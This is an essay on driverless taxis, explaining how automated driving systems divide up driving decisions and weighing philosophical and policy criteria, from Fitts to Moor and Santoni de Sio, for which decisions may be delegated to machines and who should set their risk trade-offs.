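# Which Decisions May Be Delegated to Automated Devices: Public Conditions for Trusting Driverless Cars

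## What is handed over when a car drives itself?

A driverless car does all the driving on a trip, and nobody aboard has to watch the road or take over. Its automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive the car within set conditions. Most driverless cars on public roads today work as taxis. A passenger orders one through a phone app and rides behind an empty driver's seat or, in some models, in a cabin with no steering wheel. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Amazon's Zoox, Tesla and the Chinese company Baidu run others.

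Delegating a decision means letting a person or device make it without asking each time, while someone else remains answerable for handing it over. Passengers in an ordinary taxi already delegate the steering and speed to a stranger, and rely on some authority having tested that driver. In a driverless taxi, a device built by a company makes those decisions, and nearby cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers bear part of the risk without having ordered the ride.

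### The decisions in one trip

The table lists the decisions involved in a hypothetical passenger's trip across a city at six in the evening, roughly in the order they arise. It sorts them by a scheme that the Dutch psychologist John Michon proposed in 1985. Salvucci (2006), in *Modeling Driver Behavior*, summarises the scheme's three classes: operational processes work the controls and keep the car stable, tactical processes manage safe interaction with other vehicles and the surroundings, and strategic processes handle the higher-level planning of the trip.

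| Decision | Michon's level | Who or what makes it in a driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to travel, when, and where to | Strategic | The passenger |
| Which route to take | Strategic | The company's routing software |
| Which lane to use | Tactical | The automated driving system |
| What speed suits the street | Tactical | The automated driving system |
| How large a gap to leave to the car ahead | Tactical to choose, operational to hold | The automated driving system |
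| When to yield to someone at a crossing | Tactical | The automated driving system |
| When and how hard to brake if a cyclist swerves | Operational | The automated driving system |
| Whether to cross a solid line to get round a parked lorry | Tactical | The automated driving system, sometimes with advice from a person elsewhere |
| When to stop and give up the trip | Tactical | The automated driving system, or the passenger on request |

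The passenger keeps some say over when the car stops. According to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026), Waymo and Tesla give riders a pull-over command, and Zoox has a button that connects them to support staff, who bring the car to a safe stopping point.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering vocabulary that most of the field uses, divides this list in two. The driving task covers the tactical and operational rows (steering, braking, watching the road and responding to it), but not the choice of destination, departure time or route. The United Nations body that writes vehicle rules drew the same boundary in the draft it adopted in January 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an active system performs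 the full tactical and operational functions.

This division is less clear in a taxi fleet. SAE International acknowledges that a fleet operator may automate timing, routes and even the choice of destination. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California between July and September had no rider aboard. The company's dispatching determined where the cars went on those miles, whether they were heading to a customer or waiting for one. A resident who objects to empty cars circling the block is objecting to a strategic decision, so better driving would not resolve the complaint.

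Another limitation of Michon's scheme is that it sorts decisions only by scope and time scale, so it puts crossing a solid line at the same level as an ordinary lane change. But a car that crosses the line to avoid blocking the street breaks a rule that protects oncoming traffic. Choosing a speed also involves a trade-off, between the passenger's time and the risk to a person on foot. A decision's level therefore gives little guidance on how much it matters who makes it.

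### Who has to watch the road

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the driver does everything, though emergency braking may activate briefly. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 system does both at once while the driver watches the road and responds to whatever the system misses. At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task in the conditions for which its maker designed it, but a person must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something fails, so nobody has to be ready to take over. Level 5 removes the restriction on conditions, and the system can drive anywhere a typically skilled driver reasonably could. Today's driverless taxis, which keep to particular cities and streets, are Level 4.

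*A Human Factors Perspective on Automated Driving* (Kyriakidis, de Winter and colleagues, 2017) draws a line between levels 2 and 3 of automation, where the task of monitoring the road passes from a person to the system. The line matters because people are poor at watching a machine that rarely goes wrong. Neville Stanton, one of twelve researchers interviewed for the paper in 2015, cited decades of findings that people sustain attention poorly over long periods. He also recalled Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots did not understand what had happened and put the aircraft into a stall.

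At any level of automation, a human watcher provides a second check only while paying attention, and attention is most likely to lapse during long uneventful stretches. Stanton concluded that automated cars make sense only if drivers need neither drive nor supervise and carry no liability. He thought this was rather far off, and suggested that research should meanwhile favour systems that back up a human driver, such as automatic emergency braking. This was an expert's judgement made before the first public driverless taxi service, but the reasoning about attention does not depend on when he made it.

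A person in a Level 3 car may look away from the road but must take over on request, within what may be only several seconds. Driverless cars in the sense used here begin at Level 4. Waymo's teenage passengers show how completely these cars take over the driving. According to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, passengers aged 13 to 17 in eight US cities can summon a car through an account linked to a parent's, and most of them could not legally take over the driving.

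The manufacturer assigns a car's automation level, which describes how the person and the system are intended to divide the work of driving. The level is not a safety rating, so two Level 4 cars may differ greatly in how well they drive.

### Limits, safe stops and outside help

Level 4 is possible because the system only has to work within its operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its maker designed it for. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. City taxis have wider domains, which companies can narrow. Since November 2026, Waymo has kept its passenger service off freeways but continued it on ordinary streets.

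A service area on a map can differ from the conditions a system is designed to handle. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) describes a service area of about 210 square miles where riders still cannot call a car to or from the international airport. Waymo is negotiating with airport officials, so the gap reflects permission at least as much as engineering. Judging what a system can handle therefore requires knowing which limits came from the designers and which came from lawyers, landlords or the business plan.

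Some limits also change during a trip, for example when rain starts or dirt covers the lane markings. SAE International does not treat every such change as an exit from the domain, and lets the system determine when conditions call for giving up normal driving. Recognising that a scene has become too difficult is therefore one of the delegated decisions, and an awkward one, because the problem affects the equipment that must notice it.

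When the trip cannot or should not go on, the car must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A city taxi whose steering computer develops a fault might turn on its hazard lights, move to the side of the road, park and call for help. A car on a freeway would ideally leave the moving lanes before stopping, but a stop in the lane of travel can also meet the definition. If the failure disables the automated driving system altogether, a simpler function in the vehicle may stop the car wherever it is. Engadget mentions a malfunction in Wuhan, China, that left at least 100 robotaxis standing in the middle of the road. Stopping this way may protect the people inside the car but create a hazard for those behind it.

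Often the car needs only a piece of information. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere sends the car advice or confirmation, but the car still does the driving. In one of SAE International's examples, the car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote worker looks through the cameras, identifies an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. In another, the car encounters unannounced roadworks and the worker supplies a path around them. Remote driving differs in that a distant person steers and brakes in real time.

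Hubbard counts 161,824 remote-assistance stops by Waymo in California from July to September 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides, or roughly one every 206 miles. The count shows that people still supply a small share of the judgement on these trips, even though nobody is at the wheel. It does not distinguish stops for something harmless, such as a bag the car could not identify, from stops involving a dangerous misreading.

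### How the car senses, predicts and plans

Designs differ, but the computers usually drive the car in three steps, which they repeat many times a second. The parked lorry from the table will serve as the example.

The car first senses its surroundings. Cameras supply colour and detail, radar measures distance and speed, and lidar times the return of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional outline. Waymo uses all of these, while Tesla relies on cameras. Software turns the signals into a list of objects with positions and speeds, such as a stationary lorry 30 metres ahead and a cyclist moving slowly beside it. Many systems also compare the scene with a stored map to work out where the car is.

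The software then predicts how each road user will move over the next few seconds, estimating several possible paths and the probability of each. The cyclist might wait behind the lorry or pull out around it.

The planner then generates possible paths for the car itself and scores them. In a simplified textbook form the score is a weighted sum:

*C* = *w*₁ × collision risk + *w*₂ × rule-breaking + *w*₃ × delay + *w*₄ × discomfort

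The planner chooses the path with the lowest *C*, and a controller converts it into steering, acceleration and braking. Suppose, for illustration, that crossing the solid line adds 60 points to *C* and each second of expected delay adds 1. If the paths are otherwise equal, the car will wait behind a lorry that seems likely to leave within a minute, and drive round one that seems likely to stay longer. Somebody chose the 60, or the software derived something like it from recordings of human drivers. Either way, a judgement about when to break a rule was made long before the trip. Some developers now train a single large network to go straight from sensor data to a path, and such a design may have no separate number for anyone to inspect.

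Unfamiliar scenes cause trouble mainly in the parts that engineers train rather than write by hand. During training, a program adjusts the network's settings until its outputs match the right answers for a large set of recorded scenes. The network then works well on scenes that resemble the recordings, but nothing in the training guarantees that its output will be right on other scenes, even when it reports high confidence. For example, standing water can look much like wet asphalt, and if the sensing step labels it as road, even a good planner may drive the car into it.

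Driverless cars can miss real hazards and brake for ones that do not exist. Engadget describes Zoox's recall of over a hundred cars in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke, after one drove into an active emergency, and a Waymo recall after taxis entered flooded streets. It also cites TechCrunch's reporting that sudden braking, often for debris that was not there, was the most common cause of injury among people testing the cars. Gaps in the training data would produce this pattern, but these accounts do not establish that such gaps caused each failure. Engineers cannot remove both kinds of error just by changing how much evidence the system needs before it brakes, because a system that brakes on weaker evidence will miss fewer hazards but stop unnecessarily more often.

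More data helps, and a fleet has an advantage over human drivers because one car's bad encounter can be used in the next round of training for every car. But the scenes that matter most are rare and vary widely, so correcting how the cars handle smoke may not help them handle a fallen power line.

### Driverless services in December 2026

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and reported more than 500,000 earlier this year, according to UA.News. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, says the service operates in 15 metropolitan areas. Hubbard, using data from California's utilities commission, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September and 33.3 million miles over the quarter.

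Waymo does not publish fleet sizes by city. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's September estimates of over 1,200 cars in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix. The total for all cities for which Bloomberg gave a number is at least 3,600. Other firms do part of the work of running the service. Sriram reported in November, in *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*, that the ride-hailing company Lyft books Waymo rides in Nashville and also charges, cleans and maintains the cars.

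The July recall implies Zoox had at least a hundred or so vehicles by the summer. Tesla first offered robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, and has since launched a service with its purpose-built Cybercab. Baidu's Apollo Go operates in Wuhan and other Chinese cities. Waymo had hoped to open in London by September 2026, but it lacked the permits, and Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (2026) gives 2027 as the earliest likely date.

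## By what criteria can a decision be handed to a machine?

Engineers had to divide work between people and machines long before cars could drive themselves. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a 1951 report by the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, compared what people did better with what the machines of the time did better. Engineers still call this comparison the Fitts list.

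People did better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions, and exercising judgement. Machines did better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, repeating routine work, storing information briefly and then clearing it, calculating, and doing several things at once. Later engineers drew from this the criterion that each job should go to whichever does it better. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) traces research on dividing tasks by ability back to Fitts.

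That criterion assigns braking for a swerving cyclist to the machine, which reacts faster, and interpreting a police officer's wave to a person. *Ethics and Self-driving Cars* (Santoni de Sio, 2016) reports that the Duke University researcher Mary Cummings told the US Senate in 2016 that autonomous vehicles could not follow a police officer's directions. But any list of abilities goes out of date. Fitts's team listed pattern recognition as a human strength, yet the software in a driverless taxi now identifies lorries and cyclists many times a second. The criterion remains usable only if someone keeps testing current machines on the task in question.

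Giving each job to whichever does it better, person or machine, also assumes that the jobs are separable, which in driving they often are not. If a machine steers and brakes better than a person, the person is left to watch for its rare mistakes, and people do that badly. This criterion also requires a way to measure "better". A car that brakes hard for every plastic bag will seldom hit anything in front of it, but the driver behind may well hit it.

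### Ten degrees of automation

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, so the choice is not simply between person and machine. With ordinary cruise control, for example, the driver selects a speed and the car maintains it.

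The scale for selecting an action has ten levels, which are unrelated to SAE International's six levels of driving automation. The right-hand column applies the ten levels to the case of a lorry blocking the lane beside a solid line.

| Level | What the computer does | At the parked lorry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The driver decides whether to cross the line |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | A screen shows waiting, passing and turning round |
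| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows waiting and passing |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends passing |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | The car passes once the driver presses a button |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The car passes after five seconds unless the driver objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The car passes and reports that it did |
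| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The car passes, and the driver can look up why |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer selects that | The car passes and may or may not report it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The car passes, and the driver can neither query nor stop it |

Up to level 5, a person still makes every decision, with more help at each level. Delegation starts at level 6, where the car can act without approval, though a driver who watches closely can still veto each manoeuvre. A driverless taxi works near the top of the scale for all four functions. It drops to about level 5 when it stops and waits for a remote assistant to confirm a path. In that case, a company employee gives the approval, not the passenger.

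Parasuraman and his co-authors advised designers to choose a level of automation for each function and then estimate its effect on the operator, who might become overloaded, lose track of the situation, trust the equipment too much or lose skill. Designers should next consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do, and revise the levels accordingly. Lubars and Tan class these as performance criteria, which include capability, reliability and cost.

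This is good advice for a car with a driver. But nobody aboard a driverless taxi operates it, so most of the tests on human performance apply only to remote staff. The criteria of reliability and the consequences of errors still apply, but the scheme describes only a computer and its user, so it leaves out a cyclist who is harmed by those errors.

### Wisdom or competence

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who created the early chatbot ELIZA in 1966, was troubled that users took the program to be intelligent. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should withhold some decisions from computers however well the computers perform. His argument depends on a distinction between deciding and choosing. The Social Science Research Council's summary of the book describes deciding as a computation that someone can eventually program, and choosing as a product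 of judgement, which can include emotions and other things that have no mathematical form.

Judges and psychiatrists have to choose in this sense, so their work takes wisdom. Nobody knew how to make a computer wise. Weizenbaum therefore concluded that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom" (quoted in Berry, *Judging Computation*, 2024). The word "now" suggests that progress could lift the ban. But in the same passage he wrote that even a computer's correct decisions would necessarily rest on grounds that no human being should accept, which would make the ban permanent.

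Much of driving is deciding in Weizenbaum's sense, including the planner's search for the path with the lowest score. Somebody chooses, in his sense, when they settle that crossing a solid line should add as much to the score as sixty seconds of delay. His distinction therefore separates the planner's work from that of the people who set its weights, and does not correspond to Michon's levels. It is harder to apply when software has learned the equivalent of a weight from recordings of human drivers, because the device then follows a priority that perhaps nobody chose.

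In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, rejected Weizenbaum's case for a permanent ban. He argued that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from outside a community may treat its patients better than anyone in it, and a computer that never catches an infection may still be good at choosing antibiotics. Moor held that how well a computer makes a given kind of decision is an empirical question, and he thought it was then unknown whether computers would ever match people at most kinds.

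Moor described two sorts of evidence, the record of past decisions and the justifications for them. How much each counts depends on how clear the standard for a good decision is. A bet on a horse wins or loses, so a gambler who keeps winning doesn't have to justify his picks, but a professor's grades have no such test, so judging them requires looking at the reasons. Moor's example of a computer that could justify its decisions was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. It used over 200 rules and could show which of them had led to its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

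Braking is close to the clear end of Moor's range, since everyone would call hitting the cyclist a failure. Even so, the record takes time to build, because most bad decisions in traffic don't end in a crash. Yielding is less clear. A car that waits at a crossing for someone who is only chatting on the kerb has made some sort of mistake, but people will disagree about how long it should have waited. Crossing a solid line is at the fuzzy end, where an authority would want reasons as well as a record. A car that runs on one large trained network may not provide the kind of reasons that MYCIN's rules did. Moor accepted that inspecting a program's inner workings can fill such a gap, but thought that good enough performance could in principle make this unnecessary.

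Moor also found exceptions to three rules that sound sensible. The first is that people should keep the decisions they want to make, but a computer that diagnosed illness far better than they could would save lives. The second is that people should keep the decisions they make more competently, but some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it may justify a loss of skill. The third is that computers should never make decisions people cannot override. Moor argued that if computers drove with far fewer deaths, and the accident rate soared whenever people overrode them, there would be a strong moral argument for taking the override away.

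The argument is valid for the case he imagined, in which a person grabs the controls mid-manoeuvre. It depends on the claim that overrides cause crashes, which would need evidence from real cars. It does not justify stopping a passenger from ending the trip, or an authority from taking a whole fleet off the road. Driverless taxis already roughly follow this division, since riders can ask the car to pull over but cannot steer it.

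### Where the values enter

Moor reserved one kind of decision for people. He argued that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which of them take priority, because we have no further standard by which to judge the answer. He thought this rule would limit computers very little, since people rarely revise their basic goals.

Johnson (2025) revisited the article in light of current AI in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* and disputed this conclusion. Johnson argues that values are too intertwined with computer decision making to be reserved for people in the way Moor proposed. Each time a driverless car's planner trades a passenger's delay against a risk to someone in the oncoming lane, it applies an order of priority between them. If Moor's prohibition covers every such trade, no computer may drive at all, but if it covers only grand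 aims such as protecting life, it permits any weights a company likes, since every carmaker favours protecting life.

A narrower version of Moor's rule survives the objection. People can adopt the priorities, write them down in a form that can be checked against the car's behaviour, and keep the power to change them. The car then applies values, as Johnson expects it to, but people make the final decision about what those values are. Whether passengers, companies or public bodies should make that decision is a separate question about how much each person's risk should count.

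Moor distinguished the ability to make a decision from the authority to make it. Many people could make a US president's decisions, but only the elected president has the authority to do so. Similarly, a car that brakes better than any human driver has no authority to drive on a public street until somebody grants it.

### Deferring without abdicating

In *Computers in control*, the philosopher Arthur Kuflik (1999) accepts that it can be reasonable to defer to a person or computer with greater expertise, but not to give up what he calls "background-oversight". Those who defer must be ready, at least from time to time, to review whether the expert is working as they authorised, and to revoke the authority if not.

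A regulator with access to a company's records can carry out such a review, but a passenger in the back seat cannot. California's restriction on Waymo's freeway service in November 2026 shows that an authority can withdraw permission for one kind of road without withdrawing it for others. Kuflik's requirement is compatible with Moor's case against overrides because a review takes weeks, while braking for a cyclist takes about a second.

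Another of Kuflik's conclusions, that people become more fallible when they rely on computers until they lose touch with the experience behind the programming, creates more tension. If driverless cars became so common that few engineers or officials had driven in snow, it would be harder for them to notice when a car handled snow badly. Moor's imagined case, in which people are barred from driving because they do it worse than machines, would bring that situation closer. Kuflik also thought some tasks should not be handed to anyone, such as choosing a present for a friend. Driving on a country road may be one of these tasks for a motorist who loves driving, but driving across a city plainly is not one for taxi passengers, who have long left it to strangers.

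Oversight requires more than a person who is nominally in charge. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that a computer interface can create between people and the harm they do, especially when they regard the interface as a legitimate authority. The paper presents this effect as a possibility and does not measure its size. The idea applies most directly to someone in a remote-assistance centre who approves a path on a screen, and perhaps to an engineer who adjusts a weight.

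People who work beside an automated adviser can also stop checking it, so Zerilli and colleagues (2019) set a higher bar than Moor did. According to Goodger's (2022) summary of *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, they would keep such tools out of high-stakes and safety-critical decisions, with some special exceptions, unless the tools are significantly better than people at those decisions. Moor would accept a somewhat worse machine to spare people boring or dangerous work. The stricter rule looks right on public roads, because the driver is spared the work while the extra danger falls partly on people outside the car. The argument from inattention is weaker for a driverless taxi than for a car with a human supervisor, although remote assistants and inspectors may also grow complacent.

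### Tracking and tracing

A different approach came from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and diplomats demanded "meaningful human control". Santoni de Sio applied the idea to driving in a paper for the Dutch roads authority. Meaningful control requires more than a person's presence, since someone who is present may merely press a button whenever a light comes on, but it does not require steering every movement. People can hand over a great deal and still have meaningful control if the whole system of vehicle, road and institutions responds to their practical and moral reasons.

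In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects.

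A driverless car might reach a street where firefighters have laid a hose, class the hose as a harmless mark on the road and drive over it. Tracking then fails, because the car does not respond to the reasons the passenger, the company and the fire crew all have for wanting it to stop. Tracing can still hold if an engineer knew of the weakness, approved the service anyway and accepts the blame.

Suppose an engineer knows that nobody has tested a driverless car's software in heavy rain but does not know where the company will use the car. The manager who opens a service in a rainy city does not know about this gap in testing. On dry days the car responds properly to every reason that arises, so tracking holds for now, but tracing has already failed because neither the engineer nor the manager understands both the system's limits and its use.

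Cars that share the driving with a person can fail to meet the conditions in other ways. Santoni de Sio describes drivers who trust the system too much and do not step in, and drivers who trust it too little and take over when it would have been safer. He also describes a driver who is willing to take over but gets control back with too little time to regain awareness of the road. Such a driver is present and legally in charge but lacks the capacity that tracing requires.

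The conditions are more useful for identifying bad arrangements than for confirming good ones. A car cannot fully respond to both a passenger's wish to hurry and a resident's wish for a quiet street, and tracking alone does not determine which should take priority. Santoni de Sio acknowledged in 2016 that turning meaningful control into laws and design rules was the major challenge. He also expected that automated driving would still involve a driver or supervisor in some way over the following ten to fifteen years. The arrival of driverless taxis within that time does not refute his criterion, but it shows that companies and regulators went ahead before anyone had worked it out in detail.

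### What people would hand over

Lubars and Tan studied delegation by asking people what they would prefer. They assembled 100 tasks from academic research, media coverage, well-known jobs and daily life, ranging from medical diagnosis to reading a bedtime story. They recruited participants in the United States through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk and asked each about one task. Half answered as though they would do the task themselves and half as though an expert would do it for them. They collected five answers per task in each version, 1,000 in all, and kept 992.

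Participants rated statements about their task, grouped under four factors: their motivation to do it, its difficulty, the risk involved and their trust in the AI. They then chose how far to delegate it on a scale from 1 to 4. At 1 a person works alone, at 2 the person leads and the AI helps, at 3 the AI leads and asks for help or confirmation, and at 4 the task is fully automated.

The most common answer in both versions was 2. Lubars and Tan counted an average of 3.5 or more as a preference for full automation, and none of the 100 tasks averaged that high. Scheduling an important business meeting averaged 3, diagnosing flu 2.4 and serving on a jury 1.4. Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with the belief that the AI could do the task reliably (0.52 when people imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined an expert doing it). The belief that the AI would protect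 their interests and share their values came next (0.48 and 0.52). People were less willing to delegate tasks that they thought needed social skill or creativity.

After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers were surprised to find no significant correlation between ratings of risk and delegation. The wish for an explanation of the AI's actions did not correlate significantly with delegation either. The survey does not give car companies grounds to skip explanations, since people can accept a service and still expect reasons after it injures someone.

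There are reasons for some caution about these figures. The survey's wording alone would produce nearly the same correlation with trust in the machine's ability, because people seldom want to hand a task to a device they think will fail at it. Participants agreed little with one another, and each task received only five answers, so one person can noticeably shift an average. The survey also predates today's driverless taxi services, and attitudes may have changed with experience.

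These answers have a more basic limit when applied to driving, because participants said only what they would delegate in their own tasks or in work done for them. They were not asked whether they would accept a risk from a task that a stranger had delegated, which is the position of a pedestrian when a driverless taxi approaches.

Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023) take up that position in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*. They distinguish a person's control over driving decisions from the freedom to pursue a good life through mobility. They find that control favours cars that leave some decisions to the user, while mobility favours full automation, which could let people who cannot drive because of a disability travel alone. When a decision spreads risk across the public space, they suggest that a parliament or government representing everyone should have the final authority,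 and that the people affected should be able to influence what it decides. They also argue that the debate should include whether a place needs driverless cars at all, borrowing a warning from David Collingridge's 1980 work on the control of technology about road schemes in which officials asked citizens for the best route but never whether they wanted the road.

### Six criteria and their conflicts

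None of these authors proposes all of the following criteria together, but each criterion has support among them.

- People have agreed on the aim that the device is to serve. Moor requires this for basic goals and priorities, and Santoni de Sio and Fossa add that agreement among buyers and makers is too narrow.
- The device has shown its competence at this decision. This is the core of Moor's view and of the rule drawn from the Fitts list, and Zerilli and colleagues set the bar above human performance.
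- Someone knows the limits within which that competence holds. Santoni de Sio's preferred form of shared driving confines the automated mode to conditions such as well-mapped, well-marked motorways.
- Someone can stop or correct the device. Kuflik insists on review and on the power to revoke, while Moor denies that this must include overriding each action.
- An identifiable person or organisation answers for the handover and its results. Moor holds that people have a continuing responsibility for how they use computers, and the tracing condition adds that whoever answers must understand the system.
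- Those put at risk have consented, at least through a public body that represents them. Santoni de Sio and Fossa give the reasons for this.

Weizenbaum would refuse to hand over a task that demands wisdom, even to a device that met all six criteria. His objection is strong for a judge's sentence, because the defendant may reasonably want the decision to come from someone capable of mercy. It is much weaker for emergency braking, because a pedestrian wants the car to stop and it is hard to see what compassion would add.

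Competence and consent can conflict more sharply. Suppose good evidence showed that driverless taxis would prevent several deaths a year in a city whose council refuses them. Moor argues that saving many lives is a powerful moral reason to let a medical computer decide, and the same reasoning supports overruling the council. Santoni de Sio and Fossa would leave the decision to a body that represents the people affected. Their answer seems better for public streets, because the evidence of safety comes largely from companies that profit from it, and residents may have other reasons to refuse, such as traffic or noise. But refusal would also allow preventable deaths, so a council that turned down a proven safety gain would owe its residents an explanation. The consent criterion doesn't require every pedestrian to agree individually, which societies never required before licensing human drivers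 either.

Learning a machine's limits and demonstrating its competence both require experience, some of it on real streets. In 2016, Santoni de Sio objected to letting cars learn from their mistakes there, comparing it to putting untested medicines on the market. He proposed special testing zones, which several Japanese cities had set up for robots that had already passed laboratory tests. People entering such a zone receive information about the robots, and extra insurance may cover unexpected damage. Engineers can learn a system's limits there while exposing fewer people to risk, though a car that performs well in the zone may still encounter something new outside it.

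Five decisions about driverless cars come out differently under these criteria.

| Decision | Agreed aim | Competence and limits | Stopping or correcting | Answerability and consent | May a device make it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a hazard | Avoid a crash without needless hard stops | The standard is fairly clear, so a long record can show competence | Too fast for a person to override, but an authority can pull cars off the road | The company answers, under public permission to operate | Yes, in the conditions where it has shown competence |
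| Yielding | The law settles much of it and courtesy the rest | Partly a matter of judgement, so reasons count as well as the record | The company can change the car's habits after complaints | Pedestrians bear the risk, so a public body should set the minimum | Yes, with a cautious default where signals are unclear |
| Breaking a traffic rule | In dispute, since it sets traffic flow against protection for others | A crash-free record does not show that the exception was justified | Often the car can wait and ask a remote assistant | The public has agreed to the rule, and to exceptions only if the law contains them | Only for exceptions that people have approved in advance |
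| Choosing the operating area | Mixes safety, access, profit and the interests of residents | The company knows the car, and residents know the streets | People can redraw a service area in days | The company proposes, and a public authority approves | No, though a car may stay out of conditions it cannot handle |
| Setting the acceptable risk | This decision is itself about the aim | Evidence can inform the answer, but no record can prove it right | A public body can revise it | Those exposed need a voice through their representatives | No |

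The entries on the operating area give a car more freedom to withdraw from service than to expand it. A car that meets fog outside its design conditions should be able to leave the road without waiting for permission, but it should not extend its own service into fog just because its last few trips went well. Cars that withdraw too readily could block a street, as the stranded robotaxis in Wuhan did, so people have to set the conditions under which a car may withdraw.

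The top and bottom rows are also less separate than they look in a table. Whoever sets the threshold of evidence at which a car brakes also takes a position on acceptable risk. If a public body reserves the decision about acceptable risk for itself but never asks how the company chose that threshold, it in practice leaves part of the decision to the company.

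## Who should settle the trade-offs a driverless car makes?

Even a driverless car that recognised every object and predicted every movement correctly would have to divide risk and delay among the people on the road. Someone has to settle how much room it leaves a cyclist when leaving more would slow the car, when it may break a traffic rule to pass an obstruction, and how small a gap it may merge into. These are value choices, because two people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about what the car should do. Human drivers each make these choices separately, but a company's setting applies to every car in its fleet, so a slight preference for the passenger's time affects every cyclist those cars pass.

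### Passing a cyclist on a narrow road

Take a two-way road with lanes 3.5 metres wide. A cyclist near the kerb takes up the first metre. The driverless car and an oncoming car are each 2 metres wide, and the oncoming car keeps to the middle of its lane, 0.75 metres from the far kerb. The space left over is

7 − 1 − 2 − 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 metres.

Every extra 10 centimetres the driverless car gives the cyclist leaves 10 centimetres less between it and the oncoming car. Britain's Highway Code advises drivers to leave a cyclist at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 mph, but there isn't room for that here while the oncoming car is passing.

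If the opposite lane is empty, the car can move a metre over the centre line and leave the cyclist the full 1.5 metres. The risk depends on what might come round the next bend. At 30 mph the car gains on a 15 mph cyclist by about 6.7 metres a second, so pulling out, passing and moving back takes roughly 4 seconds. In that time the car and an oncoming vehicle at the same speed would together cover nearly 110 metres. A company that requires much more clear road than this will keep its passengers waiting behind more cyclists, while accepting less puts them and the people coming the other way at risk.

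| What the car does | Cyclist | Passenger | People coming the other way | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes inside its lane, 0.5 metres from the cyclist | Highest risk | Little risk | Little risk | None |
| Crosses the centre line and leaves 1.5 metres | Lower risk | Some risk of a head-on crash | Some risk of a head-on crash | None, if the road looks clear |
| Follows until the road widens | Lowest risk | Slight risk from behind | Almost none | About 37 seconds for each 500 metres |

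Suppose, with invented figures, that the software forecasts eight serious injuries per hundred million close passes, all to cyclists. For the same number of wide passes on a stretch with a limited view, it forecasts six, two each to cyclists, passengers and people in oncoming cars. A planner that counts all injuries equally will pass wide. If the company multiplies injuries to its own passengers by *w*, the wide pass scores 4 + 2*w* against 8 for the close pass, so the car will pass close whenever *w* is greater than 2, even though the forecasts are the same. Following the cyclist would cause fewer injuries than either pass, so a company whose cars overtake at all has also chosen how much weight to give delay against injuries.

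For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues put a similar case to 18 specialists in automated vehicles, twelve from universities and six from industry. A car carrying a passenger with an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty. The experts consistently put safety first, but they were flexible about the traffic rule and weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance against each other.

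The researchers also asked more generally what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into thirteen kinds of reason, including fairness, local custom and the environment. Several answers concerned how assertively a car should drive. One expert said that a car that put zero risk above everything else might never move, and another said that needless stops and yielding would frustrate other drivers. A third wanted cars to avoid any movement that looks threatening, even if it is technically safe.

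The researchers found their experts through their own professional networks and referrals, so the interviews are better evidence of which reasons matter than of how many people hold them. The list of reasons also doesn't determine how much weight each one should get, so two of these experts could accept all thirteen and still disagree about whether the car should overtake.

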